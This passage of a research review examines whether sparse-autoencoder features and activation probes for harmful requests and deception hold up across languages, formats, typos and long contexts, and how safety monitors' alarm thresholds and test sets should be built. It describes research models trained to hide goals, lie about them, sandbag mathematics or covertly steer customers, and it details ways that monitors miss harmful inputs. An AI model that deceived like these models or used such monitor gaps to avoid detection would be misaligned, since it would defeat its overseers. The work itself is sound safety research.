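Two dictionaries of fixed random directions would have no stability, since at this size the closest match between them would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. The best single feature can therefore score high even if no feature would come back in another run. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing. Heap and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion.

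Stability distinguished a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their SAE training on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although many labels still scored well. A feature that recurs across runs on the trained model is therefore less likely to be an accident of one SAE's training. It may still be a feature for a single word, as some of the stable features in the trained GPT-2 were.

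## Whether detectors of harm and deception hold across settings

Researchers train a detector on one collection of text, but a monitoring system has to run it on whatever users and models produce. The new text may be in another language or format, or contain a kind of lie missing from the training data.

### Single features against ordinary probes

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied "answerability", meaning whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 questions about short passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. Half the questions had no answer in the passage. They searched the roughly 131,000 features of a Gemma 2 sparse autoencoder for the individual features that best separated the two halves, and trained a linear probe on the same questions. On new SQuAD questions, the best features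 were right about 80% of the time and the probe about 90%.

They then tested both on four other datasets without retraining. One dataset gives equations such as n = 17 and u = 38 and asks for n × t, which has no answer because t is missing. Another mentions an article about an actor and asks the actor's age, which is answerable when the actor is Gerard Butler but not when it is the unknown Tania Scott.

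At a late layer, the probe and several features did well on the equations. A few features also did fairly well on the actors, where the probe did badly. But the features failed on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, even though BoolQ looks much more like SQuAD than the equations do. In the abstract of a later version, Heindrich and colleagues describe the features' transfer as ranging from almost random to better than the probes.

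At an earlier layer, the SAE did have features that worked well on BoolQ, the equations or the actors, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them. Heindrich and colleagues see this as a failure of the search. But the SAE may have no general answerability feature. A feature that does well on the equations may respond only to undefined variables, and one that does well on the actors may respond to famous names. With 131,000 features to choose from, a separate search on each dataset will usually find one that works there. Combining several of the features from SQuAD raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature.

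In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built from SAE features with logistic regression on the model's activations. For eight of their 113 datasets, they made or borrowed a test set that differed from the training data. Three of these test sets changed the language, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The other two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logic. The SAE probes often transferred worse than logistic regression.

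An SAE feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The label was correct for English but omitted that limit, much like the labels Karne tested on Serbian.

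Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes transfer badly because they include irrelevant features. They had a language model rank the eight features in a probe by how relevant their labels were to the task, then kept only the top one. This raised the AUROC on the changed text by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the logic test. Both gains were much smaller than the loss from changing the text, so irrelevant features weren't the main problem.

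Ordinary probes can rely on irrelevant properties too. In a dataset of human and AI writing, one SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. The logistic regression probe also relied on punctuation, and would presumably fail on texts that all ended the same way.

Heindrich and colleagues cite a more encouraging result for SAE features as detectors of harm. Bricken and colleagues found in 2024 that features for detecting text about bioweapons could transfer well to other languages in some settings, but that the features could be less accurate when the data used for the model, the SAE and the classifier differed in format. Heindrich and colleagues regard this task as mostly a matter of vocabulary, which may make it easier than recognising an unanswerable question.

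### Features that change when the format changes

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) developed the redistribution sensitivity score to find the features that are most reliably affected when the text around a request changes but the request keeps its meaning. They record each feature's activation on the original prompt and on several variants, then subtract the original activation from each variant's.

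Let n be the number of variants, n⁺ the number in which the feature rises and n⁻ the number in which it falls. A feature has to meet two conditions:

- recurrence: (n⁺ + n⁻)/n ≥ 0.8
- direction: max(n⁺, n⁻)/(n⁺ + n⁻) ≥ 0.8

Mei and Ma use five observations, so at least four have to move the same way. The table shows three made-up features.

| Feature | Change in each variant | Recurrence | Direction | Qualifies |
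|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, −2, −4, 0, −1 | 0.8 | 1 | Yes |
| B | +3, −3, +3, −3, +3 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| C | +9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 1 | No |

Feature B changes more than A on average, but the direction of its next change is unpredictable. Of the features that qualify, the method keeps up to 20 with the largest average change, ignoring signs. The prompt's score is the average over those features.

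Mei and Ma applied this to 1,000 prompts and 27 published SAEs from eight models. One prompt was "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." They used six kinds of change:

- adding an unrelated sentence, such as one about an office window
- adding a distracting instruction
- asking the model to restate and answer the request
- putting the request in a format, for example after the word "Prompt:"
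- adding punctuation
- replacing a word, for example "Maya" with "Olivia"

The features were always read at the end of the same phrase, which all six changes left intact. In all 27 SAEs, the first four kinds of change had a larger average effect than the last two. Adding an unrelated sentence about a window reduced the overlap in active features to 0.38, compared with 0.78 for a word change that altered who bought the tickets.

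When the request was in a new format, decreases made up 77% of the total change in the selected features. A monitor that compares one of these features with a fixed threshold could therefore miss a request just because of its format.

To test whether such changes affect a harm detector, Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,800 prompts, half of them harmful, and chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless prompts in a validation set. They then ran the frozen classifiers on changed versions of the test prompts. The AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every kind of change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions changed. AUROC may not reflect changed decisions like these, or a shifting threshold.

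Mei and Ma next tried to predict which prompts the classifier would repeatedly get wrong. The simplest predictor is the margin, which is how far the original prompt's score is on the correct side of the threshold. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 2 and the threshold is 0.5, giving a margin of 1.5. In the new format, a feature with a weight of 0.6 falls by 2, which lowers the score by 1.2, and a feature with a weight of −0.5 rises by 1, which lowers it by another 0.5. The margin is then 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the classifier would probably miss the request.

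For each prompt and kind of change, they used five variants to select features and estimate the remaining margin, and ten others to count errors. They counted a repeated error when the classifier got the original prompt right but at least two of the ten variants wrong. The table shows how well each measure ranked the cases with repeated errors above the rest.

| Predictor | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
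|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Margin after changes in about 20 selected features | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Margin after changes in all features | 0.965 | 0.964 |

The full classifiers use 415 and 862 features, but the selected features contain much of the useful information. Restoring the selected features to their original values inside the classifier corrected about 72% of its errors on the changed prompts.

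This is more useful for explaining errors than for preventing them, because computing the margin requires knowing whether the prompt is harmful, which is unknown when a monitor is in use. The last row of the table is the classifier's average margin on the five variants. Someone who has already run those variants can average the classifier's scores and get a better prediction without selecting any features. The ten test variants used the same kinds of change as the first five, so the results don't show how well the method would predict errors in an unfamiliar format.

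### One deception detector or many

A model can deceive by stating a falsehood, leaving out an important fact or dodging a question. Researchers disagree about whether one probe can detect all forms of deception.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for a separate probe for each type of deception. They trained their probes on pairs of prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive person, and both continue with the same text, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learns to identify from the activations which instruction preceded the text. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the finished statement is true.

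One study trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and each of the other three factors explained less than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording of the instructions explained 71.0%. Noël's directions for detecting evaluations also depended heavily on wording.

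Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797.

The last figure is an upper bound, since some of the gain may come from choosing the best of many probes, as with PRISM's descriptions. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So some of the gain is real, but the test only shows that a probe can be chosen reliably with labelled examples of the deception in question.

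They also had the model produce examples of each type on request, to test whether the name of the type is enough to choose the probe. The matching probe was among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat the default probe in 12 cases.

Natarajan and colleagues' results support type-specific probes less strongly than their paper's title suggests. Some types of deception were easy for many of the probes to detect, and six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave very similar scores. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may partly detect a shared intention to deceive.

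In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model had to play a Boeing spokesperson and say whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The general default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for outright lies correctly classified it as honest. The researchers suggest that the default probe may react to truth-telling when the role calls for a lie. The probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested also partly tracked whether an answer followed instructions.

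All these training examples came from instructions to deceive, but a monitor also has to catch models that deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt described a situation and a fact. The instructed version told the model to be honest, make something up or leave something out. The spontaneous version only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether the answer was deceptive.

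The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception overlap but are far from identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of at most 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception and tested on new spontaneous examples.

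Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that learns to detect them also detects more obvious ones. The judge's labels were also noisier, which may have kept the probe from relying on details of the setting. The results come from one model and artificial scenarios, so the asymmetry may not hold elsewhere.

Telling fabrications from omissions transferred much worse. A three-way probe trained on instructed answers correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Instructed fabrications may not produce the same activations as spontaneous ones. A monitor for spontaneous omissions may need spontaneous training examples, which are harder to collect.

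### A probe trained on 28 kinds of data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to build a general detector by training on much more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources or settings. They defined the target as a "knowing falsehood", a statement the model believes to be false. This leaves out misleading answers that contain nothing false, so their detector covers less than the usual meaning of "deception".

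The training data mostly contains falsehoods that anyone could identify from the transcript, such as a claim that contradicts an earlier tool result. About three quarters of the transcripts are adapted from an existing dataset, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The first answer and the reply can each be honest or false, so a probe can't succeed just by learning that one of the two replies is always a lie.

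They used the same method when testing. They often added "Did you respond truthfully?" after the model's answer, filled in "Yes" and then "No", and took the difference between the probe's two scores. If a conversation raises both scores equally, the difference doesn't change, so this can correct a shifting threshold but not a reversal.

The harder tests used falsehoods that a reader couldn't detect from the transcript alone. In one, researchers had trained eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of them could give the same denial of the same goal, with one lying and the other telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, transcripts of the lies and the honest denials looked alike, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

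The result is good evidence that the probe detects something about the model's own state. Spotting contradictions within a transcript would have worked on much of the training data, but the probe can't have learned only that. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on seven of these eight models, but given this result, their finding doesn't show that the information was missing.

Across the eight models, the AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe on each model's activations, so the training data transferred rather than one fixed direction. They also kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it did not flag, which leaves out less clear cases.

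The model with the lowest score had learned to underperform deliberately in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not have believed it had this goal when asked. If so, the low score would not count against the probe, but a similar explanation could be given for any miss, so it needs independent evidence. They found some evidence for it, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. However, the example may also have made the lie easier to detect in other ways.

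Another model steered enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with free users. When enterprise customers asked about this goal, the model lied by denying it, and the probe detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.997. When free users asked, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no such goal, which resembles the "true for the character" reading of truth directions. Someone who tested the model only as a free user would have found little sign that it lied to enterprise customers.

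The probes also worked well on two other tests. One used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. The probes for every model except the smallest had an AUROC of at least 0.98, but the test included only answers that a judge rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. The other test used exam questions on which a hint had led the model to abandon an answer it gave ten times out of ten without the hint. On one benchmark for catching agents working on hidden side tasks, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

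A simple baseline with no trained probe did about as well on the hidden goals. The model is asked whether it responded truthfully, and the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" are compared. The baseline's median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe. The probe may rely on much the same information that makes the model likely to admit a lie. If so, training that made a model less likely to admit its lies might also weaken the probe, though these experiments didn't test that.

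The two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on one pair of instructions and tested for many types of deception, including evasion and concealment. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 28 kinds of data and tested only for knowing falsehoods. They also asked a direct question afterwards, which can turn very different lies into the same kind of falsehood, a false "Yes". Their results show that a broad detector of knowing falsehoods is feasible, but not that it would catch a model that misleads people using only true statements.

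### One concept or many

A probe that works in many settings may have found one concept common to all of them, or it may have learned a different rule for each. The simplest probes in *Telling FIBS* use one direction at each of six layers and have about 12,000 to 49,000 parameters. The most complex is a small neural network that combines information across tokens and layers and has about 7 to 8 million parameters. With that many, it could learn many separate rules and how to choose between them.

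The simple probes' success on the political questions suggests that detecting those falsehoods doesn't take many rules. The complex probes consistently did better on the exam questions. That could mean they had learned extra rules, but they also read more tokens, so they may have measured the same thing more accurately.

A better test would be to train the probe on only some of the 28 kinds of data and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the probe had found one concept, it should detect falsehoods in the omitted kinds almost as well as in those used for training. If it had learned many rules, its accuracy on an omitted kind should depend on whether the training data included something similar. Researchers would need to leave out whole groups of related kinds, since many kinds share the same follow-up questions.

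Even if the probe passed this test, it would still be unclear which concept it had found. "The model believes this is false" and "the model would admit this is false if asked" may coincide in all 28 kinds. Distinguishing them would require a model that knows it is lying but has no inclination to admit it.

Whether a probe has learned one general concept of lying or many separate rules matters little for the kinds of lie that a monitor's designers have already tested. A probe that catches 95% of false claims about tool results is equally useful either way. The difference matters for kinds of lie that nobody has tested. A probe that had learned one concept might well detect a new kind, so the lack of an alert would be some evidence of honesty. If it had learned 28 separate rules, the lack of an alert on a 29th kind might mean only that none of the rules applied.

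When a detector misses a lie, the natural response is to add examples of that lie if the detector relies on separate rules, but more examples may not help if it relies on one concept of deception. In that case, the designers should first check whether the threshold has shifted or whether the model represented the statement as true in that context.

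## What consistency a safety monitor should have to show

How much consistency a feature needs depends on its use. A researcher who wants examples of deception to read can work with a feature that misses most of them, because the ones it finds are still useful. A monitor that relied on the same feature would be dangerous, because people would take the absence of an alert as a sign of honesty.

| Use | What the feature has to show | What it can lack |
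|---|---|---|
| Finding texts for people to study | Some specificity, at least among its strongest firings | High sensitivity, a fixed threshold, a consistent effect |
| Raising an alarm | High sensitivity and few false alarms at one threshold, in every setting where it runs | A consistent effect; run-to-run stability, as long as nobody replaces the SAE |
| Steering the model | The expected effect on nearly all the inputs that matter | High sensitivity, a fixed threshold |
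| Explaining how the model works | All five kinds of consistency, and evidence that the model uses the feature | Nothing, though several features can meet the standard together |

A probe's success in one use is weak evidence that it will succeed in another. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, but steering with the probes didn't correct the answers in any of the seven models. In all but the smallest models, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well. The paper therefore suggests using the probes only to flag questions before the model has written anything.

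*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a probe that scored a vulnerable function higher than its corrected version in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The pairs involved kinds of weakness absent from the probe's training data. A reviewer with time for only a few functions could already use the scores to choose which to study first. But an alarm has to work on one function at a time, without the corrected version for comparison, so it needs a single threshold that works for every function. The paper describes finding such a threshold as the main step towards deployment.

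### From a ranking to an alarm

A good ranking doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists. Suppose 8% of harmless texts score higher than every harmful text, and the other 92% score lower. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of harmless texts is above the scores of all the harmful texts, so the monitor misses all of them.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that read an AI agent's activations before it acted and predicted whether it would do something unsafe. Across individual attempts, the monitor's AUROC was 0.92. Gao then used separate tasks to set a threshold meant to cause false alarms on at most 5% of tasks. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 test tasks in which the agent did something unsafe. Other monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20% of test tasks, although their thresholds were meant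 to limit the rate to 10%.

Ordinary typing errors can also make an alarm less sensitive while barely changing its AUROC. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious messages from the activations on a message's last token. They made about three small changes to each test message, such as a mistyped letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the probe detected 85.4% of malicious messages, down from 97.4%.

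One repair, training on messages with typos, reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7, but the designer has to anticipate which typos people will make. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, and reading the probe at its end, reduced the loss to 0.6 points with little extra computation. Probes that read every token in the message lost at most half a point, but one of them lost 16.8 points when every second word had a typo, compared with 6.9 for the original probe. Designers therefore need to repeat the whole test after a repair, not just the part that the monitor failed.

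Changing the dataset hurt the probe's performance much more than typos did. David and colleagues left one dataset at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on it. On the seven datasets with both malicious and harmless messages, the original probe detected an average of 39% of the malicious ones at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with a new threshold for each dataset.

### What an average hides

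Suppose a monitor catches 98% of harmful requests in nine settings and 40% in a tenth. It misses most harmful requests in the tenth setting, even though its average across all ten is about 92%, which sounds acceptable. Anyone whose requests usually have that form will usually avoid detection, whether or not they mean to.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and used what they learned to put such probes into production. Each probe had one threshold for all nine test sets. They summarised the results in a weighted error rate that counted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

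| Probe | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs | False alarms, long ordinary inputs | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |

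The first probe's weighted error was only 3.5%, even though it missed nearly nine in ten attacks in long inputs. The probe averages over all the tokens, so a long text can dilute a short harmful passage. Training on long inputs solved the problem but took 22 times the resources. The third probe, which looks for the highest-scoring short stretch of text, did almost as well after training only on short inputs. Sensitivity should be reported with the false-alarm rate, because the probe in the last row missed no attacks in long inputs but also flagged most of the harmless ones.

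False alarms can also cluster in one setting. In the tests with an agent, Gao found that a monitor using only the text raised false alarms on 2.7% of tasks overall but on 14.3% of tasks in the chat program Slack. The Slack figure is based on two tasks out of 14, so it is very rough. A report on a monitor should give the result for each setting and the number of cases behind it.

### How many cases a test needs

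A test with no misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test with no misses rules out higher miss rates with 95% confidence. With 300 cases, the limit is 1%. The exact limit is 26% with ten cases, which is the number of texts per feature in the sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues.

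The cases have to be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests make 300 texts, but a feature that misses one request may miss all thirty versions of it. The result also applies only to the kind of input the cases represent, so 300 English cases without a miss set no limit on the miss rate in Serbian.

A test in ten settings therefore needs about 300 cases in each, and more if all ten limits have to hold together. At 95% confidence, each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong could be as high as 50%. Reducing each limit's chance of error to 0.5% keeps that overall chance to at most 5%, but a 1% limit then takes about 530 clean cases per setting. Random variation also makes the worst setting look worse than it is. If a monitor misses 5% of requests in all ten settings, the highest measured miss rate will typically be near 7% with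 300 cases per setting.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Gao calculates that certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and a rate of at most 1% takes 299. One of Gao's tests had only 23 such cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the method set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao recorded this as an abstention, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

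### When harmful cases are rare

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 95% of bad transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. In a million transcripts, it would flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 of its 10,094 flags would be correct.

The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500 for half the flags to be right. Showing this would take a test on more than 31,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. Developers can get that many from ordinary use, but few published test sets are large enough.

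False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks repeatedly. Gao calculates that with a 5% false-alarm rate at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm during an agent's task is 40% over ten independent steps and 64% over twenty. The chance may be lower if the steps aren't independent. Test reports should therefore give the false-alarm rate for a whole task or conversation, since that is what a person has to review.

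One solution is to use a probe that takes little compute to select cases for a better classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on a month of real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial that ran alongside normal use. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most one in 550 of the exchanges the probe selected would be harmful, compared with at most one in five of those finally flagged. A probe that raises too many false alarms to be used alone can therefore still work well as a first filter.

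### What combining detectors buys

Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of harmful requests, and a flag from any one of them is enough to catch a request. If their misses are independent, the combination misses 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of harmful requests. If they all miss the same requests, the combination still misses 20%.

The combination also raises more false alarms. If each of three detectors has an independent 1% false-alarm rate, together they flag about 3% of harmless requests. Requiring two detectors to agree makes false alarms much rarer, but if each independently misses 20% of harmful requests, together they miss 36%.

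Detectors with the same weakness tend to fail on the same inputs. If researchers choose three SAE features from English examples, all three may miss the same requests in Serbian Cyrillic. A probe and a separate classifier that reads only the text seem more likely to have different weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers.

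A lower correlation doesn't mean that the errors are independent, so designers should count the harmful requests that every detector misses. With three detectors that each miss 20% of harmful requests, only two or three requests in 300 would get past all three if their errors were independent, but about 60 would if the detectors had identical weaknesses.

### Building the test set

The test set should change everything about an input except the concept. For a monitor of harmful requests, that means using the same requests with different:

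- **wording**, including paraphrases and ordinary typing errors
- **language**, including different scripts where a language has more than one
- **format**, such as a plain question, a list or a form
- **length**, with the request alone and at several places in a long document
- **conversation history**, with the request at the start, after a long talk about something else and after a long talk about the same subject
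- **role**, with the model as an ordinary assistant and as a character

Every version also needs harmless counterparts, so a detector that only recognizes formats can't score well, as it could on the test set Noël examined.

The most informative counterparts are near misses, which resemble the concept without being instances of it. Kramár and colleagues used questions about well-known security breaches, requests to check code for weaknesses, and conversations about security that seem like they might turn harmful but never do. The pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions are an even stricter test, because the two texts in each pair are nearly identical.

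The Serbian study by Karne shows what such a test set involves. It expanded 300 sentences into 3,600 texts by writing each sentence in four combinations of language and script, and adding a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length to each version. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, accepting 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged but only 71% of the Serbian. Most corrections were small, but without these checks an evaluator could mistake a bad translation for a failure of the feature. The checkers earned $125 to $200 per 200 sentence pairs, or roughly $1,000 for the study.

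Testing every combination would cost far more, because six properties with three versions each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Changing one property at a time takes only 13 settings but misses failures that occur only when two properties change at once, such as a rare language in a long conversation. A compromise is 18 combinations chosen so that every pair of versions from different properties occurs together at least once. With 300 harmful requests and 300 near misses in each combination, the test has 10,800 texts. Checking them at Karne's rates would cost about $7,000 to $11,000, and more if many were long.

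The test texts should also come from a different source than the training texts. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that models write almost all the training data for monitoring probes. If the same model also wrote the test texts, both sets might share the same wording patterns and gaps. The paper tested probes for three concepts on 14 separate collections of conversations, with at least four for each concept. In some experiments, the model that wrote the training data was given only the concept. In others, it was also given a description of the conversations the probe would be used on, which a monitor's designers may not have.

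### Standards that researchers have proposed

Barez and colleagues propose the broadest standard. Researchers would repeat an analysis with different random starts, settings and paraphrases, and report the fragile findings along with the stable ones. They would also test what happens when they remove a feature or keep only that feature. If removing it reduces accuracy on a task from 90% to 30%, the feature accounts for two thirds of the model's performance. Researchers would compare that drop with the drop from removing random parts of the same size. They would also measure how much of the effect is on the intended behaviour and how much is on other behaviours.

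This suits claims about how a model works, but a feature could do well on every part of it and still have no usable alarm threshold. Barez and colleagues concede that the pass marks may have no theoretical basis and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

Karne's narrower suggestion is to flag any feature that responds differently to equivalent inputs. Once a checked test set exists, this would take little work and could be run on every feature in a public directory. Nobody has yet tested how well it works. Like the paraphrase test by Huang and colleagues, it would flag some features that correctly stop firing.

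The conversations in which truth readings reversed suggest a third requirement, which is to recheck features late in long contexts. Lampinen and colleagues point out that using SAEs means assuming a feature keeps its meaning throughout a context, and they warn against relying on fixed interpretations. A reversal may affect only the subject under discussion, so rechecking takes a lot of work because each kind of conversation needs its own questions with known answers.

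Gao's standard for alarms has three levels. At the first, a probe can read the property on new inputs. At the second, it also improves on a good detector that sees only the text available at the same moment. At the third, a threshold fixed in advance works on new tasks, with enough cases to establish the rates of false alarms and misses. The second level matters because the model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the full text lacks, though they may make that information much easier to find. In a test on high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text detector raised detection from 38% to 64%, with thresholds that aimed for at most 5% false alarms. None of Gao's four tests reached the third level.

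Inputs chosen to mislead a monitor are a harder test than natural variation. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that robustness should be a required part of evaluating any concept feature.

A monitor that has passed also needs new tests when its inputs change. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, found that an SAE trained on one kind of text fits other kinds less well, because the model's activations then lie along different directions. Their remedy adjusts the SAE's decoder using new activations and no labels. But it doesn't change the encoder, so every feature fires on the same inputs as before, and a monitor that reads those features would still miss the requests it missed before the adjustment.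 The researchers also caution that a feature's meaning and effects may change even though its activations don't.

### What developers report testing

The two production studies cover different parts of this design. Kramár and colleagues tested short inputs, long inputs and conversations, including harmless examples of each. The probe they chose for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests, 6.7% of short near misses and 11.5% of near-miss conversations. It missed 26% of the conversations that gradually became harmful, three times its miss rate on short attacks. None of the nine test sets isolates the effect of language.

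Some of the sets were also small. The published false-alarm rates for near-miss conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were 61 conversations. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on those 61, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

They also trained each probe from 100 random starts and kept the version that did best on separate data. This usually lowered the weighted error by only about 0.3 points, much less than a better design did. But some designs varied widely between starts, so a test of one trained probe may not apply to a retrained copy.

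Cunningham and colleagues measured flags on the traffic the monitor would face, which no constructed test set can fully imitate. They also report a weakness on near misses, where their probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

Real traffic is less useful for finding misses, because nobody knows which of the unflagged exchanges were harmful. An overall flag rate can also hide a problem in a small group. If a language made up 0.1% of the traffic and the monitor wrongly flagged a tenth of it, the overall rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. Finding misses or false flags in that language requires a separate set of cases, labeled by people who can read it.
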